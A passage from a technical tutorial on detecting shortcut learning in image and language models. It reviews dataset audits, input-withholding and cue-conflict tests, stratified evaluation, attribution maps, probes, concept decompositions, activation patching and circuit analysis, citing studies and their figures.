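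An attribute that leaves no trace of its own in an image can still seem detectable when the label causes the input, as when a cancer changes the look of the skin. If most of the malignant images come from one year, a model could guess the year by diagnosing the lesion. G-AUDIT therefore trains one attribute predictor on the malignant images and another on the benign ones. It does not do this when the input causes the label, because splitting by the label can create false associations. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of trauma and disease as separate causes of death. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have been ill, even if wounds and illness are unrelated in the population.

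For skin cancer, they audited the public ISIC 2019 training set, which has 25,331 images. They reduced the diagnoses to malignant or benign and left out images with missing attribute values.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
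| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width have the highest scores on both measures. The audit resized every image to the same dimensions, so a model could not have used the original height directly. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that height and width are proxies for the type of camera or the clinic, which leave other traces in the image. Skin colour is fairly easy to detect but carries no information about malignancy in this dataset, so it is an unlikely shortcut.

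A mark can do harm even when its utility is low. With two equally common classes, a utility of 0.05 corresponds to a mark that matches the label about 63% of the time. To measure the harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, varied how often it matched the label, and trained a classifier for each setting. They then tested each classifier twice, once with the mark related to the label as in training and once with the relation reversed on every image. They compared the results by AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half. When the mark's utility matched that of the year or the image size, the AUC was about 0.2 lower in the reversed test.

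This figure is close to an upper bound, because the artificial mark is perfectly visible and its relation to the label reverses completely. A new clinic's cameras would more likely have no relation to the diagnosis. The figure helps in deciding which attributes to investigate first, but it does not predict the loss at the next hospital.

Some evidence suggests that the scores pick out attributes that matter to trained models. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, compared its scores with results from hundreds of trained models and reports that the method reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts that biased those models. In the intensive-care data, detectability correlated strongly with how well Drenkow and colleagues could recover each attribute from the representations of a network trained to predict death. The rank correlations were between 0.75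 and 0.92, depending on the type of model that did the detecting. These correlations don't establish that the network used the attributes, since it could represent them without using them.

G-AUDIT's utility and detectability scores can't distinguish a shortcut from a core feature, because an attribute that legitimately matters will also score high on both. Someone who knows the subject has to make that distinction based on the intended rule. G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss two attributes that predict the label only in combination.

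### Withholding the input that should matter

If a model still does well without the evidence that is supposed to decide the answer, something else in the input must be revealing the answer. Researchers made testing for this a standard check in natural language inference, where a model has to decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got about 67% right on one large dataset and 53% on another, while guessing would get about a third right. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. For example, they often used words such as "nobody" when asked for a contradiction.

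The same check works on models that answer questions about images. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of late 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images and videos, though the prompts still referred to an image. Across the six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The table shows results for two of the models on three of the benchmarks. Its figures for accuracy without images are calculated from the counts in the paper.

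| Benchmark | Random guess | GPT-5.1 with images | GPT-5.1 without | Gemini-3-Pro with images | Gemini-3-Pro without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 61.5% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 65.5% | 43.9% | 77.8% | 37.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 76.0% | 47.9% | 81.0% | 44.6% |

MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 still answered nearly half of the remaining questions correctly without seeing the images.

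The 70–80% overstates the problem because it does not account for lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy without images, but random guessing among five options would have kept 33%. Subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing from both scores lowers the 71% to 57%. The correction matters even more for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark of yes-or-no questions, where a model that scores 75% with images would keep about two thirds of that by flipping a coin. On the two medical benchmarks in the table, Gemini-3-Pro gained more from images than it scored without them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points from them. Asadi and colleagues' own counts therefore contradict their statement that the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark.

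Some of the accuracy without images is also legitimate. A medical question may come with a case history, and a good doctor could often narrow down the diagnosis from that alone. Whether relying on the history counts as a shortcut depends on the intended rule. For a benchmark of visual understanding, the rule is presumably that the answer should be based on the image.

Developers who run this test must choose whether to tell the model that the input is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro it did better without the warning in 23 subject categories, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. They conclude that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were there. That may be right, but the prompt with the warning also told the model to write out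 its reasons, so the two conditions differ in more than one way. Running both versions and using the higher score is safest, since a high score on either shows that the text alone was enough.

Training a model on the text alone is closer to the original hypothesis-only classifier. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The questions and answer options therefore contain a lot of information about the right answers. This doesn't show that the larger models exploit the same clues, because they had not been trained on the benchmark in this way.

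Asadi and colleagues also propose a filter, B-Clean, which removes every question that any candidate model answers correctly without the image. With three models, it removed 74–77% of the questions in each of the three benchmarks. Much of this could be luck. If three models guessed at random on five-option questions, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$, so the filter would remove about half of a benchmark with no textual clues. The remaining questions are also skewed towards those where the text suggests a wrong answer. That probably explains why GPT-5.1, now with the images, scored only 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, which is worse than guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute. It would be better to ask each question several times with the options in a different order and remove only those that a model consistently gets right.

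A developer can find individual suspect answers by comparing each answer with the one the model gives when the image is missing. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels answers this way, but treats the label as a proxy, because a model may give the same answer in both cases and still have used the image.

Withholding part of the input only detects cues in the part that remains. Removing the whole image from a bird classifier's input removes the water along with the bird, so the developer would have to cover only the bird. On the tumour slide, covering only the mutation's visible effects may be impossible, since M and the mutation could affect the same cells. Covering part of an image can also introduce a new cue, as blacking out the digits did in Kirichenko and colleagues' stacked images.

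### Testing where cue and answer disagree

Researchers can separate a cue from a core feature by building examples in which the two point to different answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) with HANS, a test set for language inference. They suspected that models answered "implied" whenever the hypothesis reused the words of the premise. This often works, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". In every HANS pair the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, but the premise implies the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. Models that did well on ordinary test data, including BERT, a leading language model at the time, were nearly always right when the premise implied the hypothesis and scored far below chance when it did not.

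The result on HANS is more informative than a fall in average accuracy because it shows which kind of error the model makes. A model that relies on word overlap would mistake non-entailment for entailment, while a model that is just worse at handling the new sentences would make errors in both directions. A good disagreement test therefore specifies in advance which wrong answer the suspected shortcut would give, and counts how often the model gives it.

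The classic test for image models uses pictures whose shape and texture suggest different classes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) shows a photograph of a cat altered to have the texture of elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 classified the unaltered photograph as a tabby cat with 71.1% confidence, but it classified the altered version as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence and had no cat among its top three answers.

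Modern networks still have trouble with shape. dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reports on a study that Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published in *iScience* in September 2026. They tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some were plain black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and some were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but destroyed its outline. No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions, and the networks did consistently worse than people when they had only the silhouette. Networks trained on images together with text were more like humans in general, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

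The silhouettes alone do not establish that the networks rely on texture. A black cut-out looks unlike nearly everything in a collection of photographs, so a network could fail on it because it is unfamiliar. A follow-up experiment, in which the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses, gives stronger evidence. People could still name the shapes easily, but most networks failed, and their answers for cats and butterflies included "crossword puzzle", "window grid" and "chain mail". These wrong answers fit the pattern of crosses, as a preference for texture predicts.

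Even a test with conflicting cues can be ambiguous if researchers record only whether the network got the shape right. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five high-performing networks on objects with one category's shape and another's texture. When only the outline showed the shape, the networks' answers matched the shape in 35% of trials, the texture in 27%, and neither in more than a third. Someone who saw only the 35% might conclude that the networks had answered by texture in the other 65%. People identified the shape in 87% of trials, but unlike the networks, they had been told to classify by shape.

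Researchers can sometimes design a test that a network relying only on the shortcut will always fail. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 networks on pairs of images made of the same small patches, arranged to show a different object in each image. A network gets credit only if it classifies both images correctly. A network that ignored the arrangement of the patches would give both images the same answer, so it would always fail. Random guessing succeeds less than 2% of the time. Baker and Elder (2022) had earlier rearranged animal silhouettes to break up the overall shape while preserving local features, in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*.

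Disagreement tests provide the strongest evidence available without access to the network's internals, but each one tests for only one suspected shortcut. A model that passes HANS may still rely on the word "nobody". Artificial examples may also fall outside the model's intended use. If users will never give a classifier an image of a cat filled with crosses, failure on that image matters only if it predicts failures on real images, such as animals in fog or at dusk.

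### Stratifying the results

When developers can't construct examples where the suspected cue and the answer disagree, they can often find some in the test set. They can stratify the test set, which means dividing the cases by the value of the cue and scoring each group separately. The cue is the same for every case in a group, so it can't help the model tell positive cases from negative ones within that group.

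Suppose the tumour network has learned to recognise M perfectly and answers "mutation" whenever M is present. It is right about the 120 tumours with both M and the mutation and the 760 with neither, which gives an accuracy of 88%. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random mutated tumour above a random unmutated one, with ties counted as half. The mutated tumour ranks higher when only that tumour has M, which happens in $\frac{120}{160} \times \frac{760}{840} = 67.9\%$ of pairs. The two tie when they have the same marker status, which happens in 29.8% of pairs. The AUC is therefore $0.679 + 0.298/2 = 0.83$.

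| Tumours | Number | With mutation | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With M | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0.5 |
| Without M | 800 | 40 | 95% | 0.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 88% | 0.83 |

Within each stratum, the network gives every tumour the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 and its scores can't help determine which of two patients with the same marker status has the mutation. Accuracy would have hidden this, because the network is 95% accurate on tumours without M even though it misses all 40 mutations among them.

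The overall AUC is also a poor measure of how much a network has learned beyond the marker. A better network might still rank every tumour with M above every tumour without it, but have an AUC of 0.7 within each stratum. Its overall AUC would be $0.679 + 0.298 \times 0.7 = 0.89$. This is only 0.06 higher than the first network's 0.83, even though the first network can't tell apart patients with the same marker status.

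Real pathology models have a similar problem. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined models that infer biomarkers (molecular properties of a tumour that can guide treatment) from tissue images, across multiple cancer types, datasets and modelling approaches. In the training data, biomarkers depended strongly on one another and on the clinical and tissue features that doctors record. As a result, the models learned signals that mixed these factors, and their accuracy for one biomarker varied substantially with the status of the others.

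According to Pathology in Practice's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*, the researchers want developers to test subgroups and compare their models with simple clinical baselines before considering routine use. The baseline comparison takes little effort and is worth doing first. In the invented example, a rule that uses only the M status in the patient's file has an AUC of 0.83, so a network with an AUC of 0.84 would add almost nothing for a patient whose M status is already on record.

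A low score within strata has other possible explanations. The cases in one stratum may be harder. If the mutation causes M, comparing only tumours with the same marker status removes some of the genuine signal, because M is part of the mutation's effect on the tissue. Stratifying can also uncover partial solutions that involve no misleading cue. For example, dividing sums by whether they need a carry would expose the adding network that never carries.

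Stratifying also leaves few mutated tumours in each stratum. The 800 tumours without M include only 40 with the mutation, so the AUC in that stratum would be uncertain. Stratifying by five yes-or-no attributes at once would make 32 strata, with an average of five mutated tumours in each. In practice, developers stratify by one or two attributes at a time, starting with those that scored highest in the data audit.

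### Cues that nobody listed

G-AUDIT can only score attributes that someone recorded, and disagreement tests and stratification both start from a suspected cue. Most of the procedure can therefore miss a cue that nobody thought of. The main exception is withholding input, where the text-only model found clues in the chest X-ray questions without anyone having to name them first, but this only works for cues outside the withheld part.

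Developers can partly make up for an incomplete list by recording each example's site, device, date, software version and labeler. These attributes can stand in for cues that nobody has identified. In the skin-cancer audit, image height had no plausible connection with cancer, but its high scores were a sign that something about the camera or the clinic was visible in the pictures. Similarly, a fall in accuracy on hospitals entirely absent from the training data is a reason to look for an unidentified cue.

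Neither precaution helps with a cue that is the same everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so an X-ray that shows one usually belongs to a patient who has already been diagnosed. This is true at practically any hospital, so a classifier that looks for drains would pass a test at a new hospital while missing the untreated patients who need it most. Researchers discovered this shortcut by inspecting the images. Drenkow and colleagues argue that G-AUDIT would have detected it automatically, but that would have been possible only if someone had recorded which X-rays showed a drain.

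## Checking which cues a network uses internally

Examining a network's internals can reveal cues that nobody listed and help distinguish a wrong cue from a partial solution, but some methods give stronger evidence than others. Attribution maps give the weakest evidence, since they show only which part of an image mattered. Probes show that the network's activations contain a particular cue. Concept decompositions can reveal candidate cues that nobody has named. The strongest evidence comes from interventions, where researchers change the cue and see whether the network's answer changes.

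### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each region of an image for how much it contributed to the network's answer. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, computes the map from a late convolutional layer. If $A^k$ is the grid of activations in channel $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, the map is

$$\max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

A position in the heatmap scores highly if the channels active there raise the class score. If the heatmap for a waterbird highlights the lake, the user has reason to suspect that the network relies on the background.

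A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network relies on, but not which cue it uses there. If the task is to classify hair colour and the map highlights the hair, the network could be using its colour or its length, which is a clue to gender. People also can't recognise some cues by eye. For example, networks can classify sex from brain scans, but clinicians generally can't.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations reveal a network's reliance on a spurious cue when the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted artefacts in training data, so they knew which networks relied on them, and tried attribution maps, concept-based explanations and rankings of influential training examples. None of these worked well when the user did not know the artefact in advance, especially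 if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attribution maps also flagged networks that did not rely on the artefact.

Researchers have since worked on these weaknesses separately. Comparing a network with a reference network guards against false alarms, but the user still has to name the cue. Concept decompositions can produce candidate cues without the user naming one first, though someone has to interpret them. The main experiments on these newer methods use datasets with well-known shortcuts, so they do not show whether a user who knows nothing about the shortcut would find it with these methods.

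### OSCAR

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) present OSCAR, a test that uses a whole dataset instead of inspecting single maps. The user names an attribute, such as the patient's sex, and then follows five steps.

1. Train two networks to compare with the audited one. The baseline learns the same task from data balanced for the attribute. The attribute predictor learns to predict the attribute from the same balanced images.
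2. Compute an attribution map for each of the three networks on every image in a held-out test set.
3. Divide the images into regions, average the attribution within each region, and rank the regions of each image by importance.
4. Take each region's median rank over all images. Each network now has a single list of ranks.
5. Measure how closely the audited network's list matches the attribute predictor's, after accounting for the baseline's list.

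The measure in the last step is a partial correlation. If $r_{ta}$, $r_{tb}$ and $r_{ab}$ are the ordinary correlations between the lists of the audited network ($t$), the attribute predictor ($a$) and the baseline ($b$), it equals

$$\rho = \frac{r_{ta} - r_{tb}\, r_{ab}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tb}^2)(1-r_{ab}^2)}}.$$

The correction is needed because all three networks may concentrate on the middle of the picture, where the face is. If the audited network and the attribute predictor each have a correlation of 0.8 with the baseline, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.64 between them, and $\rho$ would be 0. If their correlation were 0.9 instead, $\rho$ would be 0.72.

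Achara and colleagues trained networks on three tasks in which sex was the suspected cue. The first was to recognise blond hair in 10,000 CelebA photographs, which included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. The second was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, where nearly all the patients with fluid were women and nearly all those without it were men. The third was to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. For a ResNet-50, $\rho$ was 0.96–0.97 on CelebA, 0.90–0.92 on the X-rays and 0.89 on the brain scans (with a three-dimensional version of the network).

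They then raised the share of mismatched images in steps to 40% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy increased and $\rho$ decreased, to around zero on the X-rays and below zero on CelebA. This is better evidence for the method than the high $\rho$ values alone, because it shows that $\rho$ changes with the strength of the shortcut.

OSCAR also scores each region's contribution to $\rho$. On CelebA, the highest scores were in the lower part of the face. To test whether these regions mattered, Achara and colleagues used a mask to weaken them inside the network at test time and strengthen the regions that matched the baseline. This raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 20.8% to 74.8%, while scrambled versions of the mask left it at 21.1% on average. On the X-rays, it rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and a second network, InceptionV3, got slightly worse. The evidence for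 the shortcut's location is therefore strong for faces but weak for X-rays, where the cue may be spread over the whole image.

OSCAR's p-values are probably too small, because its significance test shuffles image regions as though they were independent. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks, since a ResNet-50 reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid before Grad-CAM enlarges the map again. OSCAR also requires roughly aligned images and attribute labels. A developer with those labels can already find the same failure more simply by scoring each group separately, so OSCAR mainly adds the location of the cue.

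### Encoded is not the same as used

Achara and colleagues also trained probes to predict gender or sex from the activations just before the final layer, both in the networks trained on skewed data and in those trained on balanced data.

| Task and network | Probe AUC, skewed training | Probe AUC, balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Hair colour, InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
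| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain scans, ResNet-50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

The two hair-colour ResNets encoded gender almost equally well, although the balanced one had a much higher worst-group accuracy. Someone who saw only the 0.972 would have picked the wrong network as the one relying on gender.

The reason is easy to see at the final layer, where the network computes a score $w \cdot h$ from its activations $h$. Let $u$ be the change in $h$ when the person's gender changes and everything else stays the same. A probe succeeds if $u$ is large compared with the other variation in $h$, while the score changes by $w \cdot u$. Suppose the first unit responds to hair colour and the second to gender, and changing the gender gives $u = (0, 2)$. The score doesn't change if $w = (3, 0)$, but changes by 3 if $w = (3, 1.5)$. The probe gives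 the same result in both cases because it is trained on $h$ and doesn't use $w$.

Removing the direction a probe finds also does not show whether a network uses the cue. When Achara and colleagues removed the gender direction from the skewed networks, classification performance did not change, even though these networks failed badly on the mismatched groups. A probe finds the direction that best separates men from women, but the final layer may use other directions that carry the same information.

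A probe is still useful for narrowing down the cues a network might be using. A cue that no probe can recover is less likely to influence the network's answers, although a linear probe can miss information encoded nonlinearly.

### Concepts that nobody named

A concept decomposition splits a network's activations into a small number of recurring patterns that a person can examine. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses one to look for shortcuts in a trained network. The method needs held-out images with correct class labels, but no labels for the background, gender or any other suspected cue.

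They start with the images that the network assigns to a class, cut patches out of them, and record the activations that the patches produce in a late layer. They then factorise the table of activations $A$ as

$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each patch activates it. No entry is negative, so concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce patterns people can recognise, such as "sea" or "feathers". On Waterbirds, Vitry and colleagues used 10 concepts per class.

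The next step is to find which concepts would have to change to correct the network's mistakes. For each misclassified image, the method calculates how the activations would have to change to lower the loss, then moves them one step in that direction without changing the network's weights. A waterbird that the network missed still looks like a waterbird, so the image probably lacks water, and the step should switch the "sea" concept on. A landbird that the network mistook for a waterbird probably has water behind it, so the step should switch "sea" off.

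Let $p$ be the share of images in which a concept is active before the step and $q$ the share after it. The concept's score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(q_{\text{missed}} - p_{\text{missed}}) + (p_{\text{false alarm}} - q_{\text{false alarm}})\big].$$

If "sea" went from 10% to 80% of the missed waterbirds and from 90% to 20% of the false alarms, it would score 0.7. The method flags any concept that scores above 0.55.

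On Waterbirds, the method flagged an average of 4.3 concepts per ResNet-18, and the patches that activated them most were over 80% background. Software that names image content labeled one landbird concept "bamboo", which matches the dataset's bamboo forests. Vitry and colleagues then suppressed the flagged concepts to see whether the network used them.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, original | Flagged concepts suppressed | Same number of random concepts suppressed |
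|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is convincing. On CelebA, the random control has a reported uncertainty of 17.9 points, so the comparison doesn't establish much. The flagged CelebA concepts also correlated only weakly with gender, and one of them seemed to capture the shape and length of hair. That could be a real discovery, since hair length is a plausible stand-in for gender and isn't part of the dataset's official "spurious attribute".

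The method assumes that misclassified images contain the core feature. If a network missed waterbirds because they were tiny or half hidden, the correcting step would add bird features, and the method might flag the bird as a shortcut. The method also has few images to analyse when a network makes few mistakes on the held-out set. The threshold of 0.55 may also be too low. On coloured digits, the highest scores in networks trained without a colour bias stayed below 0.7, so scores between 0.55 and 0.7 could be false alarms.

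*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looks for unsuspected cues in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token. Each layer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on this stream at every layer, whose features were easier to interpret than single neurons. To explain one prediction, they used gradients to pick the last-layer features that most affected the class score, then the features in the layer below that most affected those, and so on down to the first layer.

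The resulting circuits reproduced 94.1% of the class score in a standard vision transformer, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, compared with 30.2% for circuits of randomly chosen features. In a picture of a freight car, the "freight car" feature drew on three features in the layer below, for wheels, containers and graffiti. Many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti on them, so the network had learned to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car.

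For each of seven ImageNet classes where others had already reported a spurious cue, the researchers picked one image containing the cue, identified the feature for it, and switched that feature off. They then measured how well the network could separate images of the real object from images with only the cue, such as a wall of graffiti. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, and ordinary accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%). SpuFix, an earlier method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917, so one image per class gave about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. Because the cues were already known, these results don't show how often the method would find a new cue in a class that nobody suspects.

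### What happens when the cue is taken away

The most direct intervention is to change the cue in the input and keep the rest of the image the same. Researchers also intervene on activations, for example by patching them, and the two kinds of test can give different results. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) measured where the results differ.

They paired each Waterbirds image with a copy that had the same bird on the opposite kind of background, and kept only pairs where the swap clearly lowered the score of the original answer. They ran the network on both images, and at a chosen layer copied the activations at the background's positions from the swapped run into the original run. If $z$ is the original score, $z_{\text{swap}}$ the score with the swapped background and $z_l$ the score after patching at layer $l$, then

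$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z_{\text{swap}}}$$

is the share of the background's effect that the patch removes. If swapping the background lowers a score from 6 to 2, and patching an early layer lowers it to 3, $W_l$ is 0.75. A patch in a deeper layer that only lowers it to 5.6 gives 0.1.

Wang and Lu call it "lock-in" when $W_l$ stays at or below 0.2 for three consecutive tested layers. Lock-in occurred in 86–93% of the pairs across a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, on Waterbirds and a similar dataset of cars. Its median onset was 57–66% of the way through the network.

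The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, overstates the finding, because the cue stays in the image throughout. By the middle layers, the cue's influence has spread to other positions, including the bird's, so replacing the activations at the original positions no longer removes it. This is partly a result of the network's design, since a vision transformer that classifies from a separate summary token doesn't use the patch tokens after its last layer, and replacing them there can't have any effect.

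Tests that mask the cue in the input remain valid, because a network can't retain a cue it never receives. Masking a region's activations deep in the network is much less reliable. If the output doesn't change, the information may already have moved elsewhere in the network. Grad-CAM has a similar limitation, because it usually uses the last convolutional block, well past the typical point of lock-in. Even if its map highlights only the bird, those positions may by then also carry information about the background.

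The choice of what replaces the cue also matters. When Wang and Lu removed the cue from the input, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 75.8% to 85.7%, but accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. The predictions also differed from those on their reference images, with a residual of 0.36 on a scale where 0 means identical predictions. This gap must come from a difference between the two edited images, because a network that never received the cue has no influence to reset. Wang and Lu instead take it as a sign that removing a cue from the input is different from resetting its influence inside the network. A masking test should therefore try at least two replacements, such as a different real background and a plain colour, and a conclusion that depends on the choice is not reliable.

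### Where a shortcut sits in the network

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) tested whether shortcuts always form in the same layer, which would tell developers where to look. It examined how a network would have turned out if only some of its layers had learned from skewed data.

Tsoy and Konstantinov train a network's early layers on clean data and its later layers on skewed data. They do this by training two networks side by side from the same initial weights. Every batch comes in two versions, for example the same birds with random backgrounds (clean) and with matching backgrounds (skewed). The first network learns from the clean version. The second uses the first network's early layers and trains its own later layers on the skewed version. After every step, the procedure copies the first network's updated early layers into the second.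 Swapping the clean and skewed data gives the opposite hybrid. All layers get the same amount of training, and only the data differ. Freezing early layers trained on skewed data and retraining the rest on clean data would also change the training procedure, since the later layers would adapt to finished features instead of developing alongside them.

They then measure error rates on clean test data. "Encoding" is the drop in the skewed network's error when its first few blocks of layers come from clean training instead. "Forgetting" is the rise in the clean network's error when its first few blocks come from skewed training. The table shows how much each of a ResNet-18's six blocks adds to these totals, as a percentage of the extra error that skewed training causes.

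| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, watermark on small photographs | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Encoding, CelebA | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Forgetting, watermark on small photographs | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
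| Forgetting, CelebA | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcuts are not confined to any particular layer, and that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature while deep layers mostly forget the core one. Encoding does come before forgetting in every row, but it does not always happen mostly in shallow layers. For gender on CelebA, it peaks in the fifth of six blocks. Gender takes more processing than a watermark, which is a simple pattern that early layers can detect.

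"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word for what the last block does. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-18's error rate was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. With the first five blocks from skewed training and only the final layer from clean training, the error rate was about 7.4%, calculated from the table. The five blocks therefore still kept most of the information about the bird, but the final layer from skewed training had failed to use it. This agrees with what Kirichenko and colleagues found on grey backgrounds.

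The experiments on single blocks show how much the layers depend on one another. In a small vision transformer trained on the watermarked photographs, replacing one middle block with a clean one removed between 25% and 49% of the extra error. Putting one skewed block into an otherwise clean network added at most 1%, because the other blocks learned to compensate for it. An auditor who examines a single layer can easily reach the wrong conclusion. The best layer to examine varies with the cue and the architecture.

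### The minimum evidence for "the network uses this cue"

Claiming that a network uses a particular cue internally requires an intervention. A heat map, a successful probe or a concept with a suggestive name is enough to justify the intervention, but can't replace it. The developer should have at least three results.

1. Changing the cue and leaving the core feature alone shifts the network's answers in the direction that the suspected shortcut predicts. On Waterbirds, putting landbirds on water should produce more "waterbird" answers.
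2. A control edit that leaves the cue's value the same, such as replacing one forest with another, has a much smaller effect. Otherwise the network may be reacting to the editing.
3. Both results hold over many images, with more than one way of replacing the cue.

Some cues, such as a patient's sex in a chest X-ray, are impossible to edit in the input. The developer then has to suppress the concepts or features that represent the cue in the network's activations. As a control, the developer suppresses an equal number of randomly chosen ones, repeats this over several random draws, and compares the effects. If the network relies on the cue, suppressing it should change the outputs on examples where the cue and the correct answer disagree. This is weaker evidence than editing the input, because a concept labelled "sex" may also contain some of the signs of disease.

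To conclude that training on skewed data caused the reliance, the developer also needs a network trained on balanced data that reacts less to the same edit. A patch in a deep layer may have no effect only because the information has moved, so the developer has to edit the input or early layers to show that a network does not use a cue. The developer doesn't need to trace the whole mechanism for either conclusion, but does when the network fails without any misleading cue.

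## Reverse-engineering a partial solution

When no misleading cue explains a network's failure, a developer has to find out how the network computes its answers and where the computation goes wrong. Researchers have done this in detail for language models doing arithmetic and for a transformer trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. Both kinds of network contained most of what they needed to answer correctly, and many of their errors seem to come from internal signals that were too weak.

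### Arithmetic in Llama3-8B

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic by using a general algorithm, such as adding column by column, or by recalling memorised answers. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, an open model from 2024. Its tokenizer turns each whole number up to 1,000 into a single token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens and its answer is one. The model therefore doesn't receive the digits separately, and it produces the answer without writing out intermediate steps.

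They looked for the circuit with activation patching. They replaced a component's activity with its activity on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the probabilities shifted from the right answer towards the unrelated problem's answer. They did this for every attention head, which moves information between tokens, and every MLP layer, which transforms the information at each token separately.

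In the resulting circuit, the first MLP layer processes the numbers and the operator. A few attention heads copy the results to the last token, the equals sign. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then build up the answer there. A linear probe could read the right answer accurately only at this position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

To check that these components are enough, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over many arithmetic problems. They then computed the circuit's faithfulness:

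$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}.$$

$NL$ is the model's score (logit) for the right answer divided by its highest score for any token. $M$ is the intact model, $c$ is the circuit alone, and $\emptyset$ is the model with each component's output replaced by its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. The arithmetic circuit reached 0.96, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

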